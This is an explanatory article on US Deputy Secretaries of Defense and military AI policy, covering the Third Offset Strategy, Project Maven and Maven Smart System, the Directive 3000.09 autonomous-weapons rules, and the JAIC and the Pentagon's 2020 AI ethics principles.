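# US Deputy Secretaries of Defense and military AI, from Ashton Carter to Steve Feinberg

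## The deputy secretary's powers, and Robert Work's Third Offset Strategy and Project Maven

The Deputy Secretary of Defense is the second-ranking civilian in the US Department of Defense and its chief operating officer. Since 2012, deputy secretaries have written the department's rule on autonomous weapons, started its best-known AI programme, set up its AI offices and tried to buy thousands of drones. The deputy secretary has also held the title Deputy Secretary of War since September 2025, when the department took "Department of War" as a second name.

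Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Secretary of Defense* provision, the president appoints a civilian deputy with the Senate's consent, and the Secretary decides what powers the deputy has. Secretaries tend to delegate nearly all of their own. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.02, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (2025), which gives Steve Feinberg full authority to act for the Secretary except where the law forbids it. Robert Work had the same delegation a decade earlier. A deputy can therefore weigh budget options through the Deputy's Management Action Group, sign memos that bind the whole department, and create cross-functional teams, which pull staff from several offices onto one problem. Congress still controls the department's funding and sometimes refuses its requests. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest,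 2022) reported one such case.

Six Senate-confirmed deputy secretaries have served since October 2011. The dates for Carter, Work and Shanahan come from the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretaries of Defense*, Norquist's from ASMC's *Honorable David L. Norquist*, and Feinberg's from Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025).

| Deputy secretary | In office |
|---|---|
| Ashton Carter | 6 October 2011 to 3 December 2013 |
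| Robert Work | 5 May 2014 to 19 July 2017 |
| Patrick Shanahan | 19 July 2017 to 23 June 2019 |
| David Norquist | 31 July 2019 to 9 February 2021 |
| Kathleen Hicks | February 2021 to January 2025 |
| Steve Feinberg | since 17 March 2025 |

### The Third Offset Strategy

Work took office two months after Russia annexed Crimea, and for the next three years he argued that the United States was losing its technical lead in conventional war. His remedy was the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia chiefly through AI and autonomy. He explained it at length in remarks to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*).

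In Pentagon usage, an offset is a way to cancel an opponent's advantage without matching it in kind. Work counted two before the Third Offset. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had the advantage in numbers and geography along the border between East and West Germany, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons small enough for the battlefield. By the 1970s the Soviets had reached parity in strategic nuclear weapons, so the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was no longer believable. A Pentagon study begun in 1973 proposed either more usable nuclear weapons or conventional weapons that almost never missed, and the leadership chose the conventional weapons. The second offset consisted of precision-guided munitions, the sensors that direct them and, in most histories, stealth aircraft. Work credited a 1977 demonstration called Assault Breaker with shaking Soviet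 confidence. By his account, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded within five years that guided conventional weapons could stop a Soviet advance as well as tactical nuclear weapons could.

In 2015 Work saw that lead wearing away. Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons, and Iran and Hezbollah could now get the technology too. American planners had spent fourteen years on wars in the Middle East and had adapted slowly. Work cited eastern Ukraine as a warning, because commanders there reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they started transmitting by radio. American forces would also have to cross an ocean, break into a region past missiles as accurate as their own, and then keep fighting there under cyber and electronic attack.

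Eighteen months of internal studies kept arriving at the same theme, which was closer work between people and machines. Work divided it into five building blocks:

1. Deep learning systems that analyse data or react faster than a person can. For the fast reactions Work pointed to Israel's Iron Dome air defence, which works out which incoming rockets will land on bare ground and lets them fall.
2. Human-machine collaboration, in which a computer prepares the information and a person decides. The helmet of the F-35 fighter does this by merging data from all round the aircraft into one display.
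3. Assisted human operations: wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared them to the lane-departure warning in a car.
4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles share a mission, as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already did.
5. Semi-autonomous weapons that share a network and can survive jamming and cyberattack. One case was a Small Diameter Bomb modified to work without GPS.

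A "learning network" would tie these together. For example, a ship might fire seven missiles, one of which flies high to watch the enemy's defences. If that missile reports a countermeasure missing from its library, a computer ashore or afloat works out a response, and the commander changes the software of the next seven before launch. Work admitted that many in the Pentagon doubted anyone could perfect or protect such a network.

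Work also conceded that rivals would probably copy American advances in AI quickly, because the technology came from commercial companies and everyone would have it. In the 1970s, by contrast, American planners could assume that the Soviets would be unable to follow them into microelectronics. He relied instead on speed and people. He reasoned that authoritarian governments distrust their own soldiers and will drift towards full automation, while American troops with good machines will improvise better. He based this on a Soviet plan for an automated strike system and one remark by Russia's chief of the general staff about robotic units, which is not much evidence for a claim about how whole political systems will fight.

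Work's second argument for keeping people in the loop came from chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and machines. Work took this to show that a person and a computer together beat either alone.

Developments in chess have since weakened his case. In December 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned by playing itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines, and lost none. Today's engines are far stronger than any human. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, top-level games mostly end in draws, which suggests that the human partner now adds little that another engine cannot counter. Even the 2005 result was odd support for his case, because the winners were amateurs. They can hardly have contributed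 better chess than the grandmasters they beat, and were probably good at running several programs and deciding which to trust. That skill becomes less valuable as programs have fewer blind spots.

War differs from chess in ways that support Work's case for keeping a person in charge. In war, the rules change, much of the situation is hidden, and someone has to answer for a killing. These are decent reasons, but none of them comes from the chess result.

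For fiscal year 2017, the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the strategy, and $18 billion over five years, more than $6 billion of it classified, according to Inside Defense. The Diplomat's *New US Defense Budget* (2016) lists the public part: $3 billion each for getting past long-range defences, undersea warfare and human-machine teaming, $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare, and $500 million each for guided munitions and wargaming. These items total $11.7 billion, so the classified share accounts for the rest. Human-machine teaming, the supposed core of the strategy, got about a sixth of the $18 billion.

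The Department of Defense requested $582.7 billion in total that year, so the Third Offset made up roughly 0.6 per cent of the request. Federal News Radio's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President* reports that Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst, defined the strategy more narrowly and put its core spending at only about $1 billion. Work had said beforehand that the early money would go to wargames, experiments and demonstrations. Project Maven, which he started in his last months in office, put AI to use in a war.

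### The April 2017 memo

American drones were recording more video than anyone could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes footage from Iraq and Afghanistan that nobody reviewed. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a defence intelligence official unrelated to the later deputy secretary Patrick Shanahan, said in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible.

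On 26 April 2017 Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State. Work gave it three jobs: to label data and build or buy algorithms, to find the computing power to run them, and to fit the results into existing programs of record (programmes with their own continuing line in the defence budget) in 90-day sprints. The initial algorithms were to detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. If that succeeded, similar technology would go to other parts of defence intelligence. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) assured readers that the project was not SkyNet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

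The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the team, Jack Shanahan directed it and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it from day to day. The team reported directly to Work every month, starting on 1 May, five days after he signed. This direct access was the main thing a deputy could offer a small project, since the team didn't have to go through the usual hierarchy. Work left office on 19 July, after three monthly reports at most, and Patrick Shanahan inherited the project.

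In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor described how raw video was turned into a working detector. Analysts and engineers first sorted and cleaned the footage. People then marked the objects in it, with help from a commercial labelling company, so that a neural network could learn from thousands of examples what each kind of object looks like from the air. The immediate list had 38 classes of object, chosen with the Islamic State in mind. Training needed graphics processors, which the department was still buying, and outside firms competed to supply the algorithms. The last stages were to build an interface for the analyst, install the software on military systems and keep correcting it in use. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

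Maven ran labelling, computing, algorithm work and user feedback as a repeating cycle, an approach the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traced to commercial software firms. Under the usual Pentagon method, each organisation would have finished its stage before handing the work to the next. A detector trained on one landscape can fail over another, so early comments from analysts in the field were more useful than a polished product two years later. The first detectors went to the Middle East in December 2017, within the year, as Cukor had promised.

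The project also needed Silicon Valley companies, and Google was an early partner. In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop doing military work, and in June Google said it would not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

Maven's stated task was to label objects in video, and Cukor had said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The protesting employees feared how the labels would be used. Later events support them on that narrow point, because Maven grew into a system through which officers choose targets and order strikes. It doesn't follow that Google was right to leave, since the programme continued with a different supplier. In a budget exhibit for fiscal year 2020, the Department of Defense requested $221.2 million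 for Maven, whose work by then covered text as well as people, vehicles and weapons in video.

### Maven Smart System and Feinberg's memo

The programme's best-known product is now Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that puts many streams of intelligence on one map. As CSIS describes a strike, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box round a possible target in live video or satellite imagery. A user checks the detection and passes it on. The software then ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Officers used to move such information by hand between eight or nine systems.

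CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. During the war with Iran that began in early 2026, American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that the total had passed roughly 13,000 and that targeting had shrunk "from days into seconds". He also said the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the seconds presumably refer to one step of the process. These figures measure speed or volume and don't cover false detections or mistaken strikes, which one would need to know about before agreeing that faster targeting had not weakened judgement.

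Large language models came later. An anonymous intelligence official quoted by CSIS credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, and American forces used it through the system in the war with Iran. In a 2026 dispute over the terms of Claude's use, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move away from it. CSIS, writing after the dispute began, still described Claude as the model in use in the system. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results.

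Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations by region or function, were using the system by March 2026. Stanley counted more than 50,000 users in May. By September, the system's uses had spread beyond intelligence to supply, readiness and budget data, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported Stanley's estimate that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

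In 2022 the department split Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took the imagery work, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, which paid for the Smart System's licences. The NGA's part became a program of record in 2023, but the Smart System did not. It grew through a Palantir contract worth up to $480 million when the department signed it in May 2024. A year later, the contract's ceiling was nearly $1.3 billion.

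In a four-page memo dated 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System to become a program of record by the end of September. The memo contained almost two dozen separate instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The NGA would hand administration and oversight to a program office inside the CDAO, and the Army would manage the contracts. The under secretary for research and engineering would take over authorising the system's security, and could move the deadlines if a task threatened to interrupt service to troops. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they expected no trouble, while most other commands declined to discuss the transition.

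The change gives the Smart System its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg also asked for a study of whether the system should eventually move into a program office for CJADC2, the department's long-running effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for the Smart System and its companion, the Joint Fires Network. The government gets a permanent manager for the software, but Palantir still supplies it as a service. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir's product became the main command platform, the arrangement could lock the department in for a decade.

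Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw a benefit in the new status, because the armed services tend not to take on training and maintenance for a system until it is a program of record. But she worried that the change might squash what made Maven popular, since it had flourished with very little structure. Her concern is reasonable given how Work set Maven up. He gave a small team direct access to the deputy secretary and 90-day deadlines, and told it to feed its results into programs of record run by others. Feinberg's memo makes the Maven Smart System a program of record itself, which brings both stability and paperwork.

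The department has not publicly confirmed that the Smart System completed its move, so it is unclear whether the department met his deadline. Stanley described the transition as still under way in May 2026. The CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury* profile names a program director for the Smart System. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, according to a department notice carried by Newsroom America.

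## The rule on autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09 and what the deputies said about risk

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's rule on weapons that can choose their own targets, unlike Maven, which helps people choose them. Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision.

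### Carter's definitions and standard

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch, are semi-autonomous. So are weapons whose software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets, provided a person decides which ones to attack.

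The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that whether a weapon counts as autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated its software is. A simple radar-guided gun that opens fire by itself is autonomous, while a missile with advanced image recognition is semi-autonomous if its crew chose the target.

Carter required the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government described the word as flexible, since the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. On that reading, a commander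 who sends a weapon into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships might satisfy the standard without approving each shot.

Carter's directive was meant to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its operators never meant to attack. It lists many possible causes. Some are ordinary, such as human error, coding mistakes, malfunctions and poor communications, and others are enemy actions, such as cyberattacks, tampering with the supply chain, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a weapon false signals). The list ends with battlefield situations that nobody anticipated, which are the hardest to guard against because testers can only try the conditions they think of. Carter required realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and new tests whenever the software changes.

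Carter's directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target. That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Lawfare found that people inside and outside the department wrongly believed the directive banned certain weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official still cited the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop", though it contains no such statement.

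### How senior review works

What the directive does impose is senior review, an extra approval by top officials on top of the normal process for buying weapons. Under the 2023 text it runs as follows:

1. The armed service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it needs review. A flowchart helps, and a working group of officials from across the department gives advice on request.
2. If the weapon needs review, the service sends a request to the under secretary for policy.
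3. Before formal development, which begins once the preliminary design is settled, three officials must approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The officials also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
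4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place, and all three must approve again. By now they need results. The service must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, trained its operators and set up monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A full legal review completes the file.

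Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service can't avoid the second approval by calling the weapon an experiment. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive gives no threshold for "substantially", which matters a great deal for a weapon that gets frequent software updates.

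Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

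These still need ordinary testing and a legal review. Cyber capabilities and mines fall outside the directive altogether.

The deputy secretary has no part in a normal review, but in cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy to waive the review. Under Carter's version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. Hicks's version dropped that limit, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to check the legality of every autonomous weapon they acquire. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, but the deputy doesn't need consent from anyone outside the department.

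### Three cases

A warship's defensive guns may be able to detect an incoming missile and shoot it down automatically. In that mode the system is autonomous, because no operator selects the missile. It is still exempt, because sailors supervise it, it fires at equipment, and it protects a crewed ship from an attack that may leave only seconds to respond. The exemption covers only this use. The navy would need both approvals to have the same guns search a coastline for boats to attack, because that is no longer local defence.

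A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. If its operator tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model, the munition is autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group" under the directive's definitions. It fits none of the exemptions and must go through senior review twice. If the operator instead picks out one formation of tanks and the munition attacks only those tanks, it is semi-autonomous. A munition that can do both needs review, because a single autonomous mode is enough to lose the exemption.

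Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend partly on how carefully people use it, so reviewers cannot settle the classification from the design alone. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. But the same missile, fired at a crowded road on the basis of an old report, might well lock on to something else.

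Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven Smart System, doesn't need senior review. The directive doesn't apply to it unless it is part of a weapon system, and even then, showing and ranking targets for an operator is a semi-autonomous function, so the weapon is exempt from the review. This leaves a large gap, because an officer who approves dozens of recommendations an hour may contribute little judgment to each, yet nobody has to show the senior reviewers that the officer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

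CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, proposed treating the whole chain from detection to strike as one weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also require three senior Pentagon officials to review a good deal of ordinary military software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

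### What Hicks changed in 2023

Hicks's version is longer than Carter's, but its basic approach is the same. Besides the change to waivers, these are the main differences:

| | Carter, 2012 | Hicks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 pages | 24 pages |
| Help for services seeking review | None | Flowchart and working group |
| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow the department's 2020 ethical principles |
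| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses contact | Must not pick new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Person in charge | "Human operator" | "Operator" |

The last change is no cause for alarm, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The removal of the lost-contact rule is more interesting. A weapon that started choosing targets when its radio link failed would arguably count as autonomous anyway and need review. Still, designers using Hicks's version have to work out from the definitions what the weapon must not do, which Carter's version stated outright.

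In 2012 testing was supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but in 2023 the wording changed to "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is more honest, since no amount of testing can guarantee how software will behave in a war. It also gives officials more room to decide that they have tested enough.

Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the update, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He attributed the timing to a department rule that officials must reissue, update or cancel a directive after ten years. Garamone (2023), in the department's own news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, also described the core as unchanged. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 version, thought the practical additions mattered more than these descriptions suggest.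 Before the additions, someone with a new weapon might not have known whom to approach or how to start a review.

### An undefined standard and secret reviews

Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Many of the complaints concern the word "appropriate", which Hicks left undefined. A military service can always say that its weapon allows an appropriate level of human judgment, and outsiders have no fixed standard for checking that claim.

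While the department was still planning the update, Horowitz said the "fundamental approach" of Carter's directive remained sound, according to CSIS. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he said the update was meant to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way. There is a good case for a flexible standard, because requiring a person to approve every shot would make a ship's missile defence useless. A rule loose enough for missile defence would be dangerous if it also covered a drone hunting vehicles near a town.

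Flexible standards normally get their meaning from known decisions. People can learn what "reasonable" means in law by reading court judgments, but the Pentagon has published nothing comparable for its weapon reviews. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed or would be. Little had changed by the time of DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some secrecy is justified, since a list of approved weapons would help an enemy prepare. But the department could at least show whether reviewers ever reject a weapon by publishing how many they have reviewed and how many they have turned down.

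By law, Congress gets more information about autonomous weapons than the public does. A law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier law requires the Secretary to tell them within 30 days about any change to the directive.

### The deputies in their own words

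In public, deputies have often sounded stricter than the directive. In 2016 Carter, by then Secretary of Defense, told reporters that there would never be true autonomy in the use of force, because human beings would be involved. Yet his own directive has a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In a 2022 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, he explained his concern more practically, writing that if an American strike had killed civilians, he could not have told the press the next morning that the machine had made a mistake. This argument about who is accountable for a death fits the directive better than his 2016 remark does.

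Robert Work said at a *Washington Post* event in March 2016 that the department would not let a machine make the decision to kill. He made an exception for things that happen faster than a human can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, and it exempts non-lethal jamming of equipment. Its exemption for missile defence rests on the same reasoning about speed. But the directive is broader than Work's exception, because it lets senior officials approve a weapon even when a human would have time to react. Work also warned that the United States might face an opponent more willing to hand authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete.

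Five years later Work was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI. In January 2021 he said that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people in identifying targets, and that the country had a moral imperative at least to pursue that hypothesis. In its final report in March, the commission opposed a global ban, arguing that nobody could verify one and that Russia and China would probably not comply. But it wanted a clear statement that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

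The argument about verification is strong because a drone that needs an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The argument about mistakes is weaker because Work was describing a hope. Tired and frightened soldiers do misidentify targets, and a good classifier might do better in clear conditions. But the relevant evidence would come from tests with decoys, jamming and civilians nearby, and the department does not publish such results for the weapons it reviews.

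In April 2021 the Center for a New American Security published Work's principles for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat. They deal mainly with how commanders use such weapons and place responsibility on the human chain of command. Directive 3000.09 covers commanders' use of the weapons more briefly, since most of its detail concerns design, testing and approval.

In GovConWire's *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*, Hicks said the 2023 reissue would help the United States remain the global leader in "not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety". Later that year, while promoting her plan to buy thousands of autonomous drones, she said that a human is always responsible for the use of force. This claim was more careful than Carter's or Work's, because someone can be responsible for a weapon without approving its targets, as an officer is for a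 minefield.

Patrick Shanahan, David Norquist and Steve Feinberg are not known for comparable statements on lethal autonomy. Feinberg's views matter most now, because any request to waive senior review would go to him.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Carter and Hicks signed the earlier versions as deputies, so Feinberg may well sign the next one.

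The update has to match the memorandum's wider policy, which could lead to either looser or stricter rules. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and senior review could easily be counted as one. They must also make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", which has been central to the directive since 2012. Agencies must also ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. After Anthropic's refusal to allow its model in fully autonomous weapons, this requirement leaves such limits to the government's own rules, which makes the content of the directive more important.

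A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also argued that American forces depend on other countries for airfields, ports and permission to fly over their territory, and that a government might withdraw these after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy that knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the department had studied this possibility, and how it would prevent friendly fire that starts with a recommendation from targeting software, which the present directive leaves out of senior review.

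The department appears to have missed the deadline. The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relayed a *Washington Post* report. There was no public report of a new version by early December. The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first stage of readiness by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

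The same *Post* report describes United Nations talks in Geneva in September, where American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons. One would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and another would have required people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Several of the deleted passages resembled parts of Hicks's directive. This is only a hint of the administration's thinking, because a government may resist an international commitment while keeping a similar rule at home.

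Congress has been working on its own rules through the annual defence bill. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the senior review process into law, so that no deputy or secretary could abolish it by signing a new directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the bill's other requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The department would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would allow it to help with nuclear targeting.

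The committee's text also begins to define "appropriate". It requires "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a provision that Small Wars Journal traced to Senator Mark Kelly, another Arizona Democrat. That phrase is about as vague as the old one. The requirements for supervision, shutdown and records are more useful, because an inspector could check them. The bill is not hostile to autonomous weapons, since it also urges the department to make the most of them.

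The looser House bill tells the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the decisions to the department. The House passed it in July on a mostly party-line vote while the Senate's version was stalled, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported. Neither set of provisions binds the Pentagon unless both chambers agree on a single text and it becomes law. Even the stricter Senate version would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against a capable enemy, and the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

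## AI offices, ethical principles and strategies from Shanahan to Feinberg

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but the Pentagon also uses AI to forecast repairs, sort intelligence and draft documents. For AI in general, deputies have relied on a central office, ethical principles and a series of strategies. Since 2018 the office has had three names and has reported to three officials.

### Patrick Shanahan and the JAIC

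On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, signed the memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, an unrelated Air Force general who had been directing Maven. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the memo gave Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, no clear role in the centre, although he was a far more prominent advocate of AI than Deasy.

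The JAIC's job was to build tools, data stores and standards that the whole department could share. The armed services and defence agencies had to "coordinate" with Deasy on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, and they kept full authority over smaller ones. A project the size of Google's first Maven contract, which was for $9 million, would have fallen below that threshold.

FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that the JAIC had to vet the larger projects first. But Jack Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, told a Senate subcommittee that the JAIC would control neither the projects nor their funding. He said it would press the services to use common tools, test rigorously and share what they learned. As a coordinator, the JAIC could therefore advise the Army on an expensive project but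 had no obvious way to stop it.

The JAIC also had little money, having received less than $90 million by February 2019, and its staff were military personnel on loan. Deasy said it would succeed if the services found its tools useful enough to adopt. Maven was the first of its "National Mission Initiatives". Others predicted when helicopter parts would fail and mapped the edges of wildfires from aerial video. Deasy defended the wildfire work as practice, since software that searches large areas of video has many military uses.

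Patrick Shanahan also approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018. The Department of Defense released an unclassified summary the following February, describing the JAIC as the strategy's "focal point". The JAIC would supply a shared foundation that units in the field would build on with their own experiments. The department acknowledged that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error", and promised research into systems that have fewer accidents, resist hacking and can explain their outputs. It also promised to study "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact and which tests of each system alone could miss.

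The strategy still lacked ethical principles, which an advisory panel was drafting. Deasy said the work was too urgent to wait for them. That was reasonable for helicopter maintenance, but Maven had been used in a war for more than a year.

### The 2020 principles and Norquist's data strategy

The panel was the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers. It spent 15 months on the principles, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Secretary Mark Esper adopted them on 21 February 2020 for both combat and non-combat uses, and the JAIC became responsible for coordinating their use. The last column below applies each principle to an imagined program that looks for military trucks in drone video.

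| Principle | What the department requires | What the engineer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use "appropriate" judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Show the analyst the image behind each detection, and record who acted on it |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Check whether the program mistakes farm trucks for military ones more often in some regions |
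| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the system, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | Keep the training footage, labels and software versions, so that an investigator can find out why the program flagged a bus |
| Reliable | The system has defined uses, and staff test it within those uses throughout its life | State that the program works over desert in daylight, and keep it from use over snow until it passes tests there |
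| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Raise an alert when false detections jump, and give the operator an off switch |

An inspector can check for records, test results and an off switch. The equitable principle is looser, because a team can take "deliberate steps" and still field a biased system. The board had proposed that the department "avoid" unintended bias, but the department committed only to "minimize" it. None of the principles sets an acceptable error rate, so someone still has to decide how often a system may misidentify objects such as buses.

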